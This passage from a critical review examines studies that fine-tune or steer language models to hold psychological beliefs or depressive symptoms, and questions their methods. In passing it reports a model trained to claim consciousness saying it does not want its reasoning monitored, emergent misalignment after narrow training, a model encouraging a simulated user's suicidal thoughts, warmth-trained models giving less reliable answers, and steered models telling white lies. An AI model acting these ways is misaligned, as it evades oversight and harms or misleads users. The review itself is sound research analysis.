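The valence term is 1 for replies of the trained valence and −1 for the others. The other two terms are each 1 or 0. After "incapable" training, incapable replies therefore gained 0.36 more than worthless ones. The coefficient for the trained belief stayed positive, at 0.51, after the researchers controlled for each reply's similarity in meaning to the training text.

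The 0.17 means that training on "incapable" made *capable* replies more likely than worthy or lovable ones. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the changes follow Beck's three domains, but a model that had only become more inclined to talk about ability would show the same pattern. If that inclination favoured capable and incapable replies equally, it would account for nearly half of the 0.36. The three terms also explained only 42 per cent of the variance in models left out of the fitting, while the reliability of the data was about 0.66, so some consistent effect of training is still unexplained.

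Another control is less informative than it looks because of how the researchers defined specificity, which was the shift towards the target belief minus the average shift towards the other two negative beliefs. Replacing some replies written from the target belief with replies written from the other two reduced specificity more than neutral replacements did, and the researchers conclude that the spread requires reactions from a single belief. But training on the other two beliefs would be expected to lower this number whether or not beliefs organise anything in the model.

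### "I don't know"

Beck's theory also predicts behaviour, so Wu and colleagues gave the models tasks unrelated to the inventory. Before running each task, they predicted which pair of beliefs would affect the results most.

In one task, they added the option "I don't know" to 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Without that option, the incapable and capable versions of each model answered about the same number of questions correctly. The table covers only the questions that both versions answered correctly without the "I don't know" option.

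| Model and seed | Probability of "I don't know", incapable version | Capable version | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, seed 42 | 9.8% | 3.1% | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, seed 7 | 12.1% | 4.4% | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, seed 123 | 12.9% | 3.7% | 3.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 20.3% | 3.6% | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 14.7% | 3.6% | 4.0 |

The models had not simply copied "I don't know" from their training replies. The phrase appeared in 4 of the 343 replies used to train the incapable belief and in 5 of those used to train the worthless belief, yet the worthless belief had a smaller effect on this task in every set. The ratios compare two opposite beliefs, so they don't show how much the incapable version differed from the original model.

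A second prediction also held in all five sets. Versions trained on "worthless" were less likely than "worthy" versions to state a need of their own, such as rest or fair treatment. The difference was 12.5 to 15.3 points in the first four sets and 6.9 in Gemma. The differences for the other two pairs of beliefs were smaller.

Other tasks fitted the theory less well. Under the theory, feeling incapable should affect a model's stated confidence more than feeling worthless does, but in the first Llama set the two mattered about as much: the worth pair differed by 2.44 points on a nine-point scale and the competence pair by 2.33. Models with positive beliefs accepted unfair divisions more often, the opposite of the prediction. The unlovable belief had no clear behavioural signature. Some effects varied greatly with the random seed. When a user challenged an answer, the incapable version of Llama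 changed it more often than the capable version did, by 37, 11 and 47 points across the three seeds, while Qwen and Gemma showed almost no difference.

Wu and colleagues reproduced the behavioural effects of training in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model by giving the original models a description of the belief, sometimes with examples. In Llama 3.1 8B, a one-sentence statement of the belief increased giving up on hard problems by 33.5 points, compared with 13.0 for training. The researchers conclude that the behaviour follows from the belief and not from fine-tuning itself. But it may equally follow from information about how an incapable person would act, which the original models had already learned.

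### One direction, and what remains without it

If all the levels share one source, it should be visible in the activations. For each belief, Wu and colleagues subtracted the original model's average activations on the 12 automatic-thought items from the trained model's to get a direction. In three models, the directions from two random seeds were almost identical, with cosine similarities of 0.97 to 0.98.

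This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because each direction includes everything that training changed. All the adapters made the model answer briefly, in the first person, as an ordinary person would. Suppose this shared change has length 5 and the belief-specific part has length 1. Two seeds might then give the directions (5, 1, 0) and (5, 0, 1). The belief-specific parts have nothing in common, but the cosine between the two directions is 25/26, or about 0.96.

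Steering was a better test. The researchers added each direction to the original model at three layers and three strengths, giving nine settings. A setting passed if it shifted answers at the untrained levels towards the right belief and favoured that belief over the other two of the same valence. Llama 3.1 8B passed in 7 settings, and Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B in 5 each. The largest shifts were 13.9, 5.8 and 7.5 points respectively, about 30 to 60 per cent of what training had achieved. These came from the best of the nine settings, so a typical setting would have done less. The results suggest that a direction derived from reactions alone contains some information about how a particular belief affects coping, memory and explanation.

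Wu and colleagues then removed the part of an adapter's weights that was specific to its belief. In Llama 3.1 8B, the trained belief had made up 51.1 per cent of choices of its valence. Removal lowered this to 44.8 per cent, whereas a complete loss of specificity would have lowered it to 33.3. The share fell similarly in Qwen, from 50.5 to 43.4, but only from 49.8 to 46.5 in Gemma. Removing the part specific to another belief of the same valence changed almost nothing, so the effect was selective. But about two-thirds of the belief's advantage in Llama survived. This may be because the removed part was estimated from adapters trained with other seeds, and each seed may store the belief partly in different weights. The experiment supports a component shared across seeds, but falls well short of showing that the belief depends on it.

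### Results that do not fit a core belief

Beck places core beliefs at the bottom and automatic thoughts at the surface. Wu and colleagues varied which level they trained and found that the effects did not spread in any particular direction between levels. They describe the shifts as similar at every level, although the average shifts were nearly twice as large for statements of belief as for coping. The differences between levels were smaller on a finer measure based on the probabilities of all six replies.

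Training on "unlovable" raised choices of "worthless" by 13.7 points and of "unlovable" by only 9.5. The clinicians had also confused these two beliefs more than any other negative pair, so the replies may not separate them well. When the researchers used established questionnaires for self-esteem, loneliness and self-efficacy, scores depended on whether the belief was positive or negative but did not reliably separate the three domains. This is a serious problem by Campbell and Fiske's standard, because the evidence for distinct beliefs depends largely on one instrument, which was written using the same definitions of the beliefs as the training text.

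The instilled belief also depended very little on the situation. The researchers scored every reply again after the neutral prompt "Say something" and subtracted these scores, leaving only the part of the training effect that was specific to the situation. This reduced the shift in Llama 3.1 8B from 23.3 to 6.1 points, and the remaining shift no longer favoured the trained belief over others of its valence. Beck's schemas are supposed to lie dormant until a fitting event activates them, whereas this model seems to have become more likely to produce incapable-sounding sentences whatever had happened. Competence beliefs also did not show up more strongly in situations about achievement, nor did connection beliefs in situations about other people.

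It is also doubtful that the belief was about the self. Presenting the same sentences as the thoughts of someone called Sam reduced the shift in Llama 3.1 8B from 22.0 to 16.5 points, and presenting them as examples on a therapy worksheet reduced it to 11.2. Compared with models trained on Sam's thoughts, models trained on their own replies changed slightly more in judgements about themselves than about Sam. But within each version of the training, judgements about the self, Sam and a stranger called Jordan changed by nearly the same amount, whereas people who believe they are incapable do not usually think everyone else is too.

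Wu and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They also say that their results can't distinguish Beck's theory from others that divide beliefs about the self into the same three domains. They did show that training a model on a few hundred reactions can produce a change that extends to new kinds of questions and is partly specific to one belief, but the evidence doesn't establish that this change is a core belief.

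### A belief or a character

Research on personas, the characters a model can adopt, offers another explanation. A persona vector is the difference between a model's average activations when its responses show a trait and when they do not. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers can extract one automatically from a verbal description of the trait, then use it to monitor or suppress the trait.

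Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped a wider range of characters by having three models play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and averaging the activations for each. Between 4 and 19 dimensions accounted for 70 per cent of the differences between roles, and the main one measured how closely a role resembled the usual helpful assistant. The base version of Gemma 2 27B had nearly the same dimensions when it processed the same responses, so the model had probably learned them before it became an assistant. Conversations with emotionally vulnerable users pushed models away from the assistant role. Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts, and keeping its activations within a normal range along the main dimension reduced this behaviour.

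Training on incapable reactions might move a model to a different place among these characters. That would explain why the change appears even after "Say something", why it has no order among levels and why a prompt can produce the same behaviour. The change in the model's judgements about Jordan is harder to explain this way.

The most direct causal evidence in persona research concerns emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model misbehave much more widely. In the original experiment, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, and the models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that a few directions present in the model before the narrow training are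 responsible for this effect. Removing them from the activations throughout training lowered broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero, and adding them to the model without the narrow training raised it to as much as 45.4 per cent.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, similarly found that a model's activations on test questions before narrow training predicted how aligned its answers were afterwards. Both results suggest that narrow training draws on something the model already has. However, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason narrow training generalises so broadly as an open question. It compares each harmful training set with a matched harmless one to separate real generalisation from other effects of training.

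The belief adapters did not make models misaligned in this sense. At most 0.1 per cent of their answers to Betley's questions counted as misaligned, compared with 8.9 to 17.4 per cent for adapters known to cause the problem. So if the belief adapters select a character, it isn't a malicious one. Wu and colleagues did not remove persona directions during training, which would test more directly whether the two kinds of spread have a similar cause.

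*Consciousness Cluster* reports that after GPT-4.1 was trained on 600 examples of claiming to be conscious, it expressed new preferences, such as not wanting anyone to monitor its reasoning. One reader argued in a comment that these preferences are hardly new, because the original model already had moral views about how to treat a conscious AI and the trained model was applying them to itself. Similarly, a model that describes itself as incapable could infer that it should say "I don't know". That inference would still be a belief in the functional sense if it guided behaviour consistently, but it would not need a schema of the kind Beck described.

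### Training on choices, warmth and traits

The study closest to this one is Milano and Marocco's *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*. They gave models everyday situations with four possible responses and trained them to output only the number of a depressive or paranoid one, so the models never practised writing gloomy sentences. The table shows how much probability the Qwen 2.5 14B versions then gave to pathological answers on two clinical questionnaires.

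| Training | Depression questionnaire | Paranoia questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy choices | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Depressive choices | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| Paranoid choices | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| Random choices | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Generally negative choices | 0.82 | 0.66 |

Training on general negativity raised the depression score almost as much as depressive training did. The depressive model differed in its low paranoia score, so a study without the paranoia questionnaire would have had little reason to call it depressed. The questionnaires also resembled the training task, since both required the model to select a numbered option. But training also changed how the models completed open sentences. After "I feel", the Llama version trained on healthy choices favoured "grateful", and the depressive version favoured "tired".

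Training on a style can have broad effects too. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, rewrote the replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer and trained five models on them. Errors on factual and medical questions rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and the gap between warm and original models was widest when users expressed sadness. Training two of the models on colder replies did not have this effect, so the warmth mattered, not just the extra training. A core belief isn't needed to explain these errors, because the warm models may have learned that warm people avoid contradicting someone who is upset.

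Even training intended to leave personality alone can change it. *Persona Cartography* (2026) describes adapters that raise or lower each of the Big Five traits. Each adapter changed its target trait most, but a control adapter, trained not to alter any trait, made Llama 3.1 8B apologise for correct answers almost as often as the agreeableness adapter did. A factor analysis of 2,500 conversations with the same model found four factors (tone, initiative, didacticism and epistemic caution) rather than the five found in humans. If "I don't know" answers vary with epistemic caution, the incapable adapters may have changed a trait of the model's own that only partly corresponds to a human belief about competence.

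A trained belief can also be tied to a role. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona* reports that a model trained on documents saying that Qwen3 held a false belief acted on that belief only when a prompt identified it as Qwen3. The beliefs that Wu and colleagues instilled were more persistent, keeping 44 to 88 per cent of their effect when the model had no system prompt or a standard assistant prompt. The researchers did not test whether the beliefs would last through a long conversation or survive contrary evidence. In people, that durability is much of what distinguishes a core belief from a passing thought.

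Nobody appears to have published an independent replication or a detailed critique by early December 2026. Six of the ten models have results from only one random seed. Wu and colleagues ran the full set of behavioural tests on only three models, and four of the tests on a fourth, Qwen3.5 9B. On publication, they plan to release the inventory, the training text and the score of every item, but to restrict access to the adapters, which reproduce distressing thoughts.

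## Evidence from networks of symptoms inside models

Wu and colleagues looked for a single belief behind a model's thoughts, memories and ways of coping. In the network theory of mental disorder, developed by the psychologist Denny Borsboom, a disorder does not need a single source because its symptoms can sustain one another. Lee and colleagues, including Borsboom, looked for such symptoms inside language models.

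### Symptoms as causes

On the conventional view, an underlying depression causes a patient's insomnia, guilt and loss of interest, much as a tumour can make someone cough up blood. *A network perspective on suicidal behavior* sets out the network view, on which symptoms occur together because they affect one another. *A new conception and subsequent taxonomy of clinical psychological problems* explains that, on this view, symptoms are parts of the disorder rather than measures of an underlying condition.

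Both views can explain why symptoms last, since a hidden cause may last too. They differ over what happens when someone changes only one symptom. If a treatment improves only sleep, the network view predicts that mood may improve as well, whereas on the conventional view mood should stay low because the depression is still there. *Network-based methods for psychometric data of eating disorders* defines one symptom as a cause of another if some possible intervention on the first would change the probability of the second. Few treatments affect only one symptom, so this test is hard to run on patients, but steering seems to make it possible in a language model.

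### When a loop outlasts its trigger

Cramer, van Borkulo and colleagues (2016), in *Major Depression as a Complex Dynamic System*, turned the theory into a model that can run on a computer. Each symptom is on or off, and the probability that symptom $i$ is on at step $t$ is

$$P(x_i^t = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,b_i - A_i}}, \qquad A_i = c\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j^{t-1}.$$

Here $b_i$ is a threshold, $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection from symptom $j$, and $c$ strengthens or weakens all the connections together.

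Two symptoms are enough to show how a loop works. Suppose guilt and low mood each have a threshold of 3, affect only each other, and have probabilities that represent levels of activity between 0 and 1. An outside influence holds guilt at 1 until low mood settles, then stops.

| | Guilt, connection of 2 | Low mood, connection of 2 | Guilt, connection of 6 | Low mood, connection of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
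| While guilt is held at 1 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| One step after release | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Two steps after | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Long afterwards | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

With the weak connection, low mood never gets strong enough to revive guilt and both die out, while with the strong one, each keeps the other above 0.9 indefinitely. But if nothing had ever pushed guilt up, the strongly connected pair would have stayed at about 0.07. The pair therefore has two stable states, and its history determines which one it is in. Both symptoms would have to fall below 0.5 before they died out on their own. Researchers call this dependence on history hysteresis, which *Modeling brain, symptom, and behavior in the winds of change* describes as the tendency to stay in a new state until the outside pressure drops well below the level that caused the change.

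Cramer and colleagues simulated 14 symptoms of depression, with thresholds and connections estimated from interviews with 8,973 twins. In the weakly connected version ($c = 0.8$), up to seven symptoms sometimes appeared together and then went away on their own. In the strongly connected version ($c = 2$), the system quickly entered a depressed state and never recovered. The simulation shows that feedback loops between symptoms can produce a lasting disorder, but it is weak evidence that they do so in patients. The connections were estimated from differences between people at one interview, and Cramer and colleagues acknowledge that they may not hold within one person over time.

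### A unit for each symptom

To look for such a network in a language model, Lee and colleagues needed to measure and change each symptom separately. They chose 12 symptoms of depression and mania in advance and trained a supervised sparse autoencoder, which learns from labelled sentences as well as from activations. In an earlier version of the study, the loss for a sentence with average activations $x$ and symptom labels $y$ was

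$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{MSE}(x, \hat{x}) + \mathrm{BCE}(y, \hat{y}) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j\,\lVert w_j\rVert_2.$$

The first and third terms serve the same purpose as in an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The second term, which is added, penalises wrong predictions about which symptoms the sentence expresses. Here $m$ is the number of units, $z_j$ is the activity of unit $j$, and $w_j$ is its direction.

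The labels directly shape a symptom's unit because the same number determines both the unit's activity and the autoencoder's estimated probability of the symptom. A value of 2 gives an activity of 2 and a probability of 0.88, while a value of −2 gives an activity of 0 and a probability of 0.12. The unit is therefore active exactly when the estimated probability is above 0.5, so it works as a probe that also has a steering direction.

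In the earlier version, units detected their symptoms with an average sensitivity of 0.87 and a specificity of 0.99. GPT-4o or a smaller version of it wrote the test sentences, GPT-4o checked them, and the researchers discarded any with doubtful labels. These sentences were tidier than real patients' writing. Lee and colleagues also trained units for perfectionism and some other patterns, but dropped them because steering with them worked relatively poorly.

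The labels also often overlapped. Only 29 per cent of the sentences labelled "anxiety" and 37 per cent of those labelled "catastrophic thinking" had no other symptom label. This overlap is realistic, since anxious people do expect catastrophes. But a direction learned from such sentences may represent several symptoms at once, which would make it a poor tool for changing only one.

### Fifty rounds of questions

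In the main experiment of the latest version, a model answered 30 questions in each of 50 rounds. Some questions were about how it would act, such as how it would respond to someone it had harmed. Others were directly about symptoms, such as "Do you tend to want to harm yourself?" The prompt described the model as "capable of subjective experience". From the second round on, the model could see answers from the previous round.

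The researchers steered the model with one symptom's direction during rounds 1 to 25, while it answered four of the 30 questions, and stopped steering for rounds 26 to 50. They repeated this ten times for each of the 12 symptoms. Other symptoms became active along with the steered one, and the activity could outlast the steering, as it does for the strongly connected pair in the table above. In the earlier version, which used 22 questions and 100 rounds, the symptoms mostly stayed inactive without steering, so the questions alone did not produce the effect.

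But the prompts may have contributed to this. The earlier version's prompt asked for thoughts "that have not been expressed in the previous answers". If a model has just read several gloomy answers and must add something new in reply to a question about guilt, it could easily express guilt. The researchers also recorded only the highest activity that each unit reached in a round, so one guilty answer out of 22 was enough for guilt to count as active. They had a reasonable motive for this method, which was to stop the steered symptom from dominating the results, but it makes symptoms look more widespread than an average would.

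After the steering stopped, the symptoms carried over from one round to the next only because the model read its earlier answers and wrote similar ones. Deleting the transcript would therefore end the loop. This dependence on the transcript complicates any claim that the model itself has entered a lasting state, though it makes little practical difference to the operator of an AI agent that keeps and rereads a long record of its own work.

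### Inferring causes from the rounds

Lee and colleagues then used the J-PCMCI+ algorithm to infer which symptoms caused which. For example, it draws an arrow from guilt to hopelessness if guilt in one round helps predict hopelessness in the next after accounting for the other symptoms. They repeated the analysis on 1,000 resampled versions of the data and dropped any arrow that appeared in fewer than 70 per cent of them. They then trained a small neural network to predict each symptom from its apparent causes. In the earlier version, which used simpler equations, the inferred network contained many loops and explained about 55 per cent of the variance in activity data held out from fitting.

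The algorithm assumes that no hidden variable inside the system influences several symptoms. Lee and colleagues call this assumption strong and often difficult to justify, though common in practice. Here it rules out the main rival theory before the analysis begins. Suppose the model has only a general level of gloom, which has a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 from one round to the next. Guilt and hopelessness each equal this gloom plus separate noise, also with a variance of 1, and neither affects the other. Each symptom then has a variance of 2, the two covary by 1 within a round, and either covaries by 0.8 with the other in the next round. If we predict hopelessness from both symptoms in the previous round, they get the same weight $\beta$, and

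$$2\beta + \beta = 0.8, \qquad \beta \approx 0.27.$$

Predicting guilt gives the same result. The analysis would produce arrows in both directions, creating a false loop. Resampling would not remove the loop, because the same pattern would be present in every resample.

If gloom were the only cause of hopelessness, raising guilt alone would not change hopelessness. Steering can therefore test whether guilt causes hopelessness, but the analysis also assumes that steering with a symptom's direction acts directly on that symptom only. Lee and colleagues justify this by the way the autoencoder links each direction to its own unit, and by the finding that stronger steering raised the matching symptom's activity. Both could be true even if steering also affected other symptoms directly. If the guilt direction also makes the model gloomier in general, hopelessness will rise whether or not guilt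 causes it.

A cleaner intervention would be to steer the model towards guilt, replace only the guilty answers in the transcript with neutral ones, and see whether hopelessness falls in the next round. If it did, the guilty answers would have been contributing to the hopelessness.

Nunes, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *A critical evaluation of dynamical systems models of bipolar disorder*, reviewed 26 studies that modelled changes in mood or activity over time. They point out that a recurrent neural network is flexible enough to reproduce most series of this kind, so a good fit may reveal little about the mechanism. The same problem applies to the simpler networks that Lee and colleagues fitted.

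### Counselling and coconuts

The latest version also tested whether the symptoms affect behaviour outside the questionnaire. In one simulation, another model described a personal problem to a steered model over five rounds. The steered model judged how serious the problem was and how well it could help, then chose to help, avoid, apologise, criticise or tell a white lie. In the other simulation, two models played a game for coconuts in which they exchanged messages, then each chose to invest, raid the other player or do nothing. Lee and colleagues compared about 300 steered and 300 unsteered runs for each symptom and concluded that activating the symptoms produces dysfunctional behaviour.

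These results extend the evidence from what a model writes about itself to what it chooses. They do not test the network theory, because the steering stayed on throughout. To test it, the researchers would have had to stop steering before the first decision and see whether the symptoms still affected the choices.

The researchers also compared steered runs with unsteered runs, not with runs steered in a random direction at the same strength. Only one of the five actions in the counselling simulation was to help, so a model that had become confused and picked at random would help 20 per cent of the time and look withdrawn, critical and deceitful. When calculating percentage changes, the researchers added 0.01 to both averages to avoid dividing by zero, which can make a small change in a rare behaviour look large. If lying never occurred in 300 unsteered runs and occurred 15 times in 300 steered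 ones, the averages would be 0 and 0.05, and the reported increase would be $0.06/0.01 - 1$, or 500 per cent.

In the game, it is unclear which behaviour is dysfunctional. The table shows how many coconuts a player gains or loses in a round.

| Player's choice | Other player invests | Other player does nothing | Other player raids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | −1 |
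| Raid | +1 | +1 | −2 |

Within a single round, raiding is never worse for a player than investing and is sometimes better. Over five rounds, a raider can still end up worse off, because two players do best as a pair when both always invest, and a raid may provoke retaliation. Even so, a model that raids more often after steering may simply be pursuing its own gain.

### Instructions to behave normally

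People with depression usually can't stop being depressed on request, and Lee and colleagues looked for similar persistence in a model. In the earlier version, they ended the 100 rounds by asking the model to forget the discussion, asking it to act as a normal AI, promising rewards, or threatening punishment. When average activity had been above 0.1, where 1 was the highest value in the training data, none of these instructions brought it down to nearly zero.

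An instruction such as "Act like a normal and neutral AI agent" might fail to stop symptoms simply because the transcript contained a lot of them. The latest version therefore compares transcripts in which several symptoms were active together with transcripts in which steering had activated one symptom and suppressed the rest. The two kinds of transcript had about the same total symptom activity. Models then answered the questions again with such an instruction added. Symptoms persisted more when they had been active together, as one would expect if they support each other.

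This is the best-designed experiment in the study, but the transcripts differed in other ways. The joint-symptom transcripts came from rounds 25 and 50, after the model had rewritten its answers many times, while the single-symptom transcripts came from round 1, with steering on all 30 questions. A speaker consumed by guilt but otherwise untroubled is also an unusual character, which a model may drop more readily than a familiar one.

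Three large models, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B, wrote all the transcripts, and twelve models then responded to them. This made the comparison between models fairer, but it also meant that most of the twelve were continuing another model's answers. When a small model continued the symptoms, it was responding to a text and could not have been stuck in a state of its own, because nobody had steered it and it had no earlier rounds.

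### Larger models and larger claims

The two versions make different claims. The earlier one argued that a model contains separate symptom units, that their activity can spread and trap the model, and that a network of causes with loops causes this. The latest version treats the network as a structure that exists in many models and argues that running it produces dysfunctional behaviour. It adds that the structure becomes denser and its effects stronger as models get larger.

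| | Earlier version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | 14, including anxiety and anger | 12, from depression and mania |
| Models | Gemma 2 27B | Twelve |
| Rounds with steering, then without | 50, then 50 | 25, then 25 |
| Behaviour outside the questions | Not tested | Counselling and game simulations |
| Comparison for resistance | More and less active transcripts | Joint and single symptoms, equal total activity |

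Testing a broader range of models is an improvement, since a single model could have been unusual. The trend with size is harder to interpret. Larger models keep track of long transcripts better, which would help them stay consistent with any set of earlier answers. They are also usually better at following instructions, so it is somewhat surprising that they resisted correction more. But each model needs its own autoencoder, and if symptoms are easier to detect in larger models, more symptoms will appear to be active together even if the models behave identically. Twelve models are also too few to separate the effect of size from differences between model families.

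Both versions conclude that the computations of psychopathology described by the network theory have "already emerged" in language models.

### What related words can do by themselves

Guilt, low mood and pessimism are close in meaning, and people often write about them together. Any model that has learned this will tend to mention another once one has come up. *Rethinking psychometrics through LLMs* shows how much of the structure of questionnaires is present in their wording. Language models compared the meanings of items on a scale of depression, anxiety and stress. For 95 per cent of the items, the three closest in meaning included the one that correlated most with that item in people's answers. For a Big Five personality questionnaire, the figure was 82 per cent. A press release from idw, a German science news service, reports a similar result for GPT-3, Llama and BERT. Using only the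 wording of four clinical questionnaires, these models recovered which symptoms tend to occur together in more than 50,000 completed questionnaires.

People may speak of guilt and low mood together because one really does cause the other. But in a language model, the association in text could produce the whole pattern without any disorder. Lee and colleagues' choice of symptoms makes this more likely, because they left out sleep disturbance, slowed movement, and processes such as impaired attention. Many of the network theory's standard examples depend on such symptoms, as when insomnia causes fatigue and fatigue makes it hard to concentrate. Those links run through the body and would exist even if nobody wrote about them. The remaining links are between thoughts, where it is hardest to tell whether one causes the other or they are just often mentioned together.

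A control experiment could separate the two. The researchers would choose 12 non-clinical attitudes, such as thrift, patience, love of routine and dislike of waste, that match the symptoms in how often they occur together in text and how similar their directions are. They would then run the same 50 rounds with equally direct questions. Lee and colleagues describe no such control. Nunes and colleagues include a similar comparison in their test for computer models of a disorder. Such a model should reproduce the features of the disorder but not those of a comparison condition.

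If thrift and patience spread, persisted and resisted correction as much as guilt and pessimism, the experiment would have shown that models generally tend to stay consistent with related things they have already written. The loops would still be real, and a network theorist could reply that healthy attitudes sustain themselves too, but nothing would justify calling the finding an emergence of psychopathology. If average activity in round 50 were instead 0.30 for the symptoms and 0.05 for the attitudes, relatedness alone could not explain the difference, and the claim that psychopathology had emerged would be much stronger.

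### Mimicry, persona and coherence

Lee and colleagues reject the idea that the models are only matching patterns in human writing. They produced the behaviour by adding a single vector to the activations, without specially tuned prompts or retraining. They conclude that the behaviour may be a feature of the model's internal processing and more than superficial mimicry. This argument has force against the earlier questionnaire studies, which did not examine models' internals, but it does not exclude pattern matching, which is also internal processing. Lee and colleagues themselves suggest that models learned these relations from language.

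Another possibility is that steering makes the model adopt a persona, such as a depressed person answering a survey, and that the persona brings the other symptoms with it. The prompt's statement that the model can have subjective experiences would encourage this. Lee and colleagues can reply that models kept showing symptoms after being explicitly asked to act like a normal AI, a request that a model merely playing a role would have followed. But a page of earlier answers in character also acts as a kind of instruction, and it may influence the model more than one added sentence does. The persona account is close to the common-cause view, since one hidden variable, the character, would produce all the symptoms. A researcher could test the persona account by holding the model's activations steady along the persona directions that Lu and colleagues mapped, steering towards guilt, and checking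 whether the other symptoms still follow.

Whether the symptoms come from a persona makes little difference to their theory of disorder, because an agent stuck in a despairing character could still fail at its task. They define a symptom in an AI system as a distinct, dysfunctional pattern of thought or behaviour that generalises across contexts. This definition doesn't require the model to feel anything, and they don't claim that it does.

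The argument from joint activation is their best answer to the objection that models merely keep their answers coherent. A transcript full of guilt was easier to shake off than one with the same amount of activity spread over several symptoms, whereas the two should have been equally hard to shake off if only coherence mattered. But coherence depends on how well the answers fit together as well as on how strongly they express a symptom. Guilt, hopelessness and low mood make a more coherent speaker than guilt alone, so the coherence account predicts the same result. Repeating the comparison with thrift, patience and love of routine would test whether any set of attitudes that fit together becomes harder to shake off.
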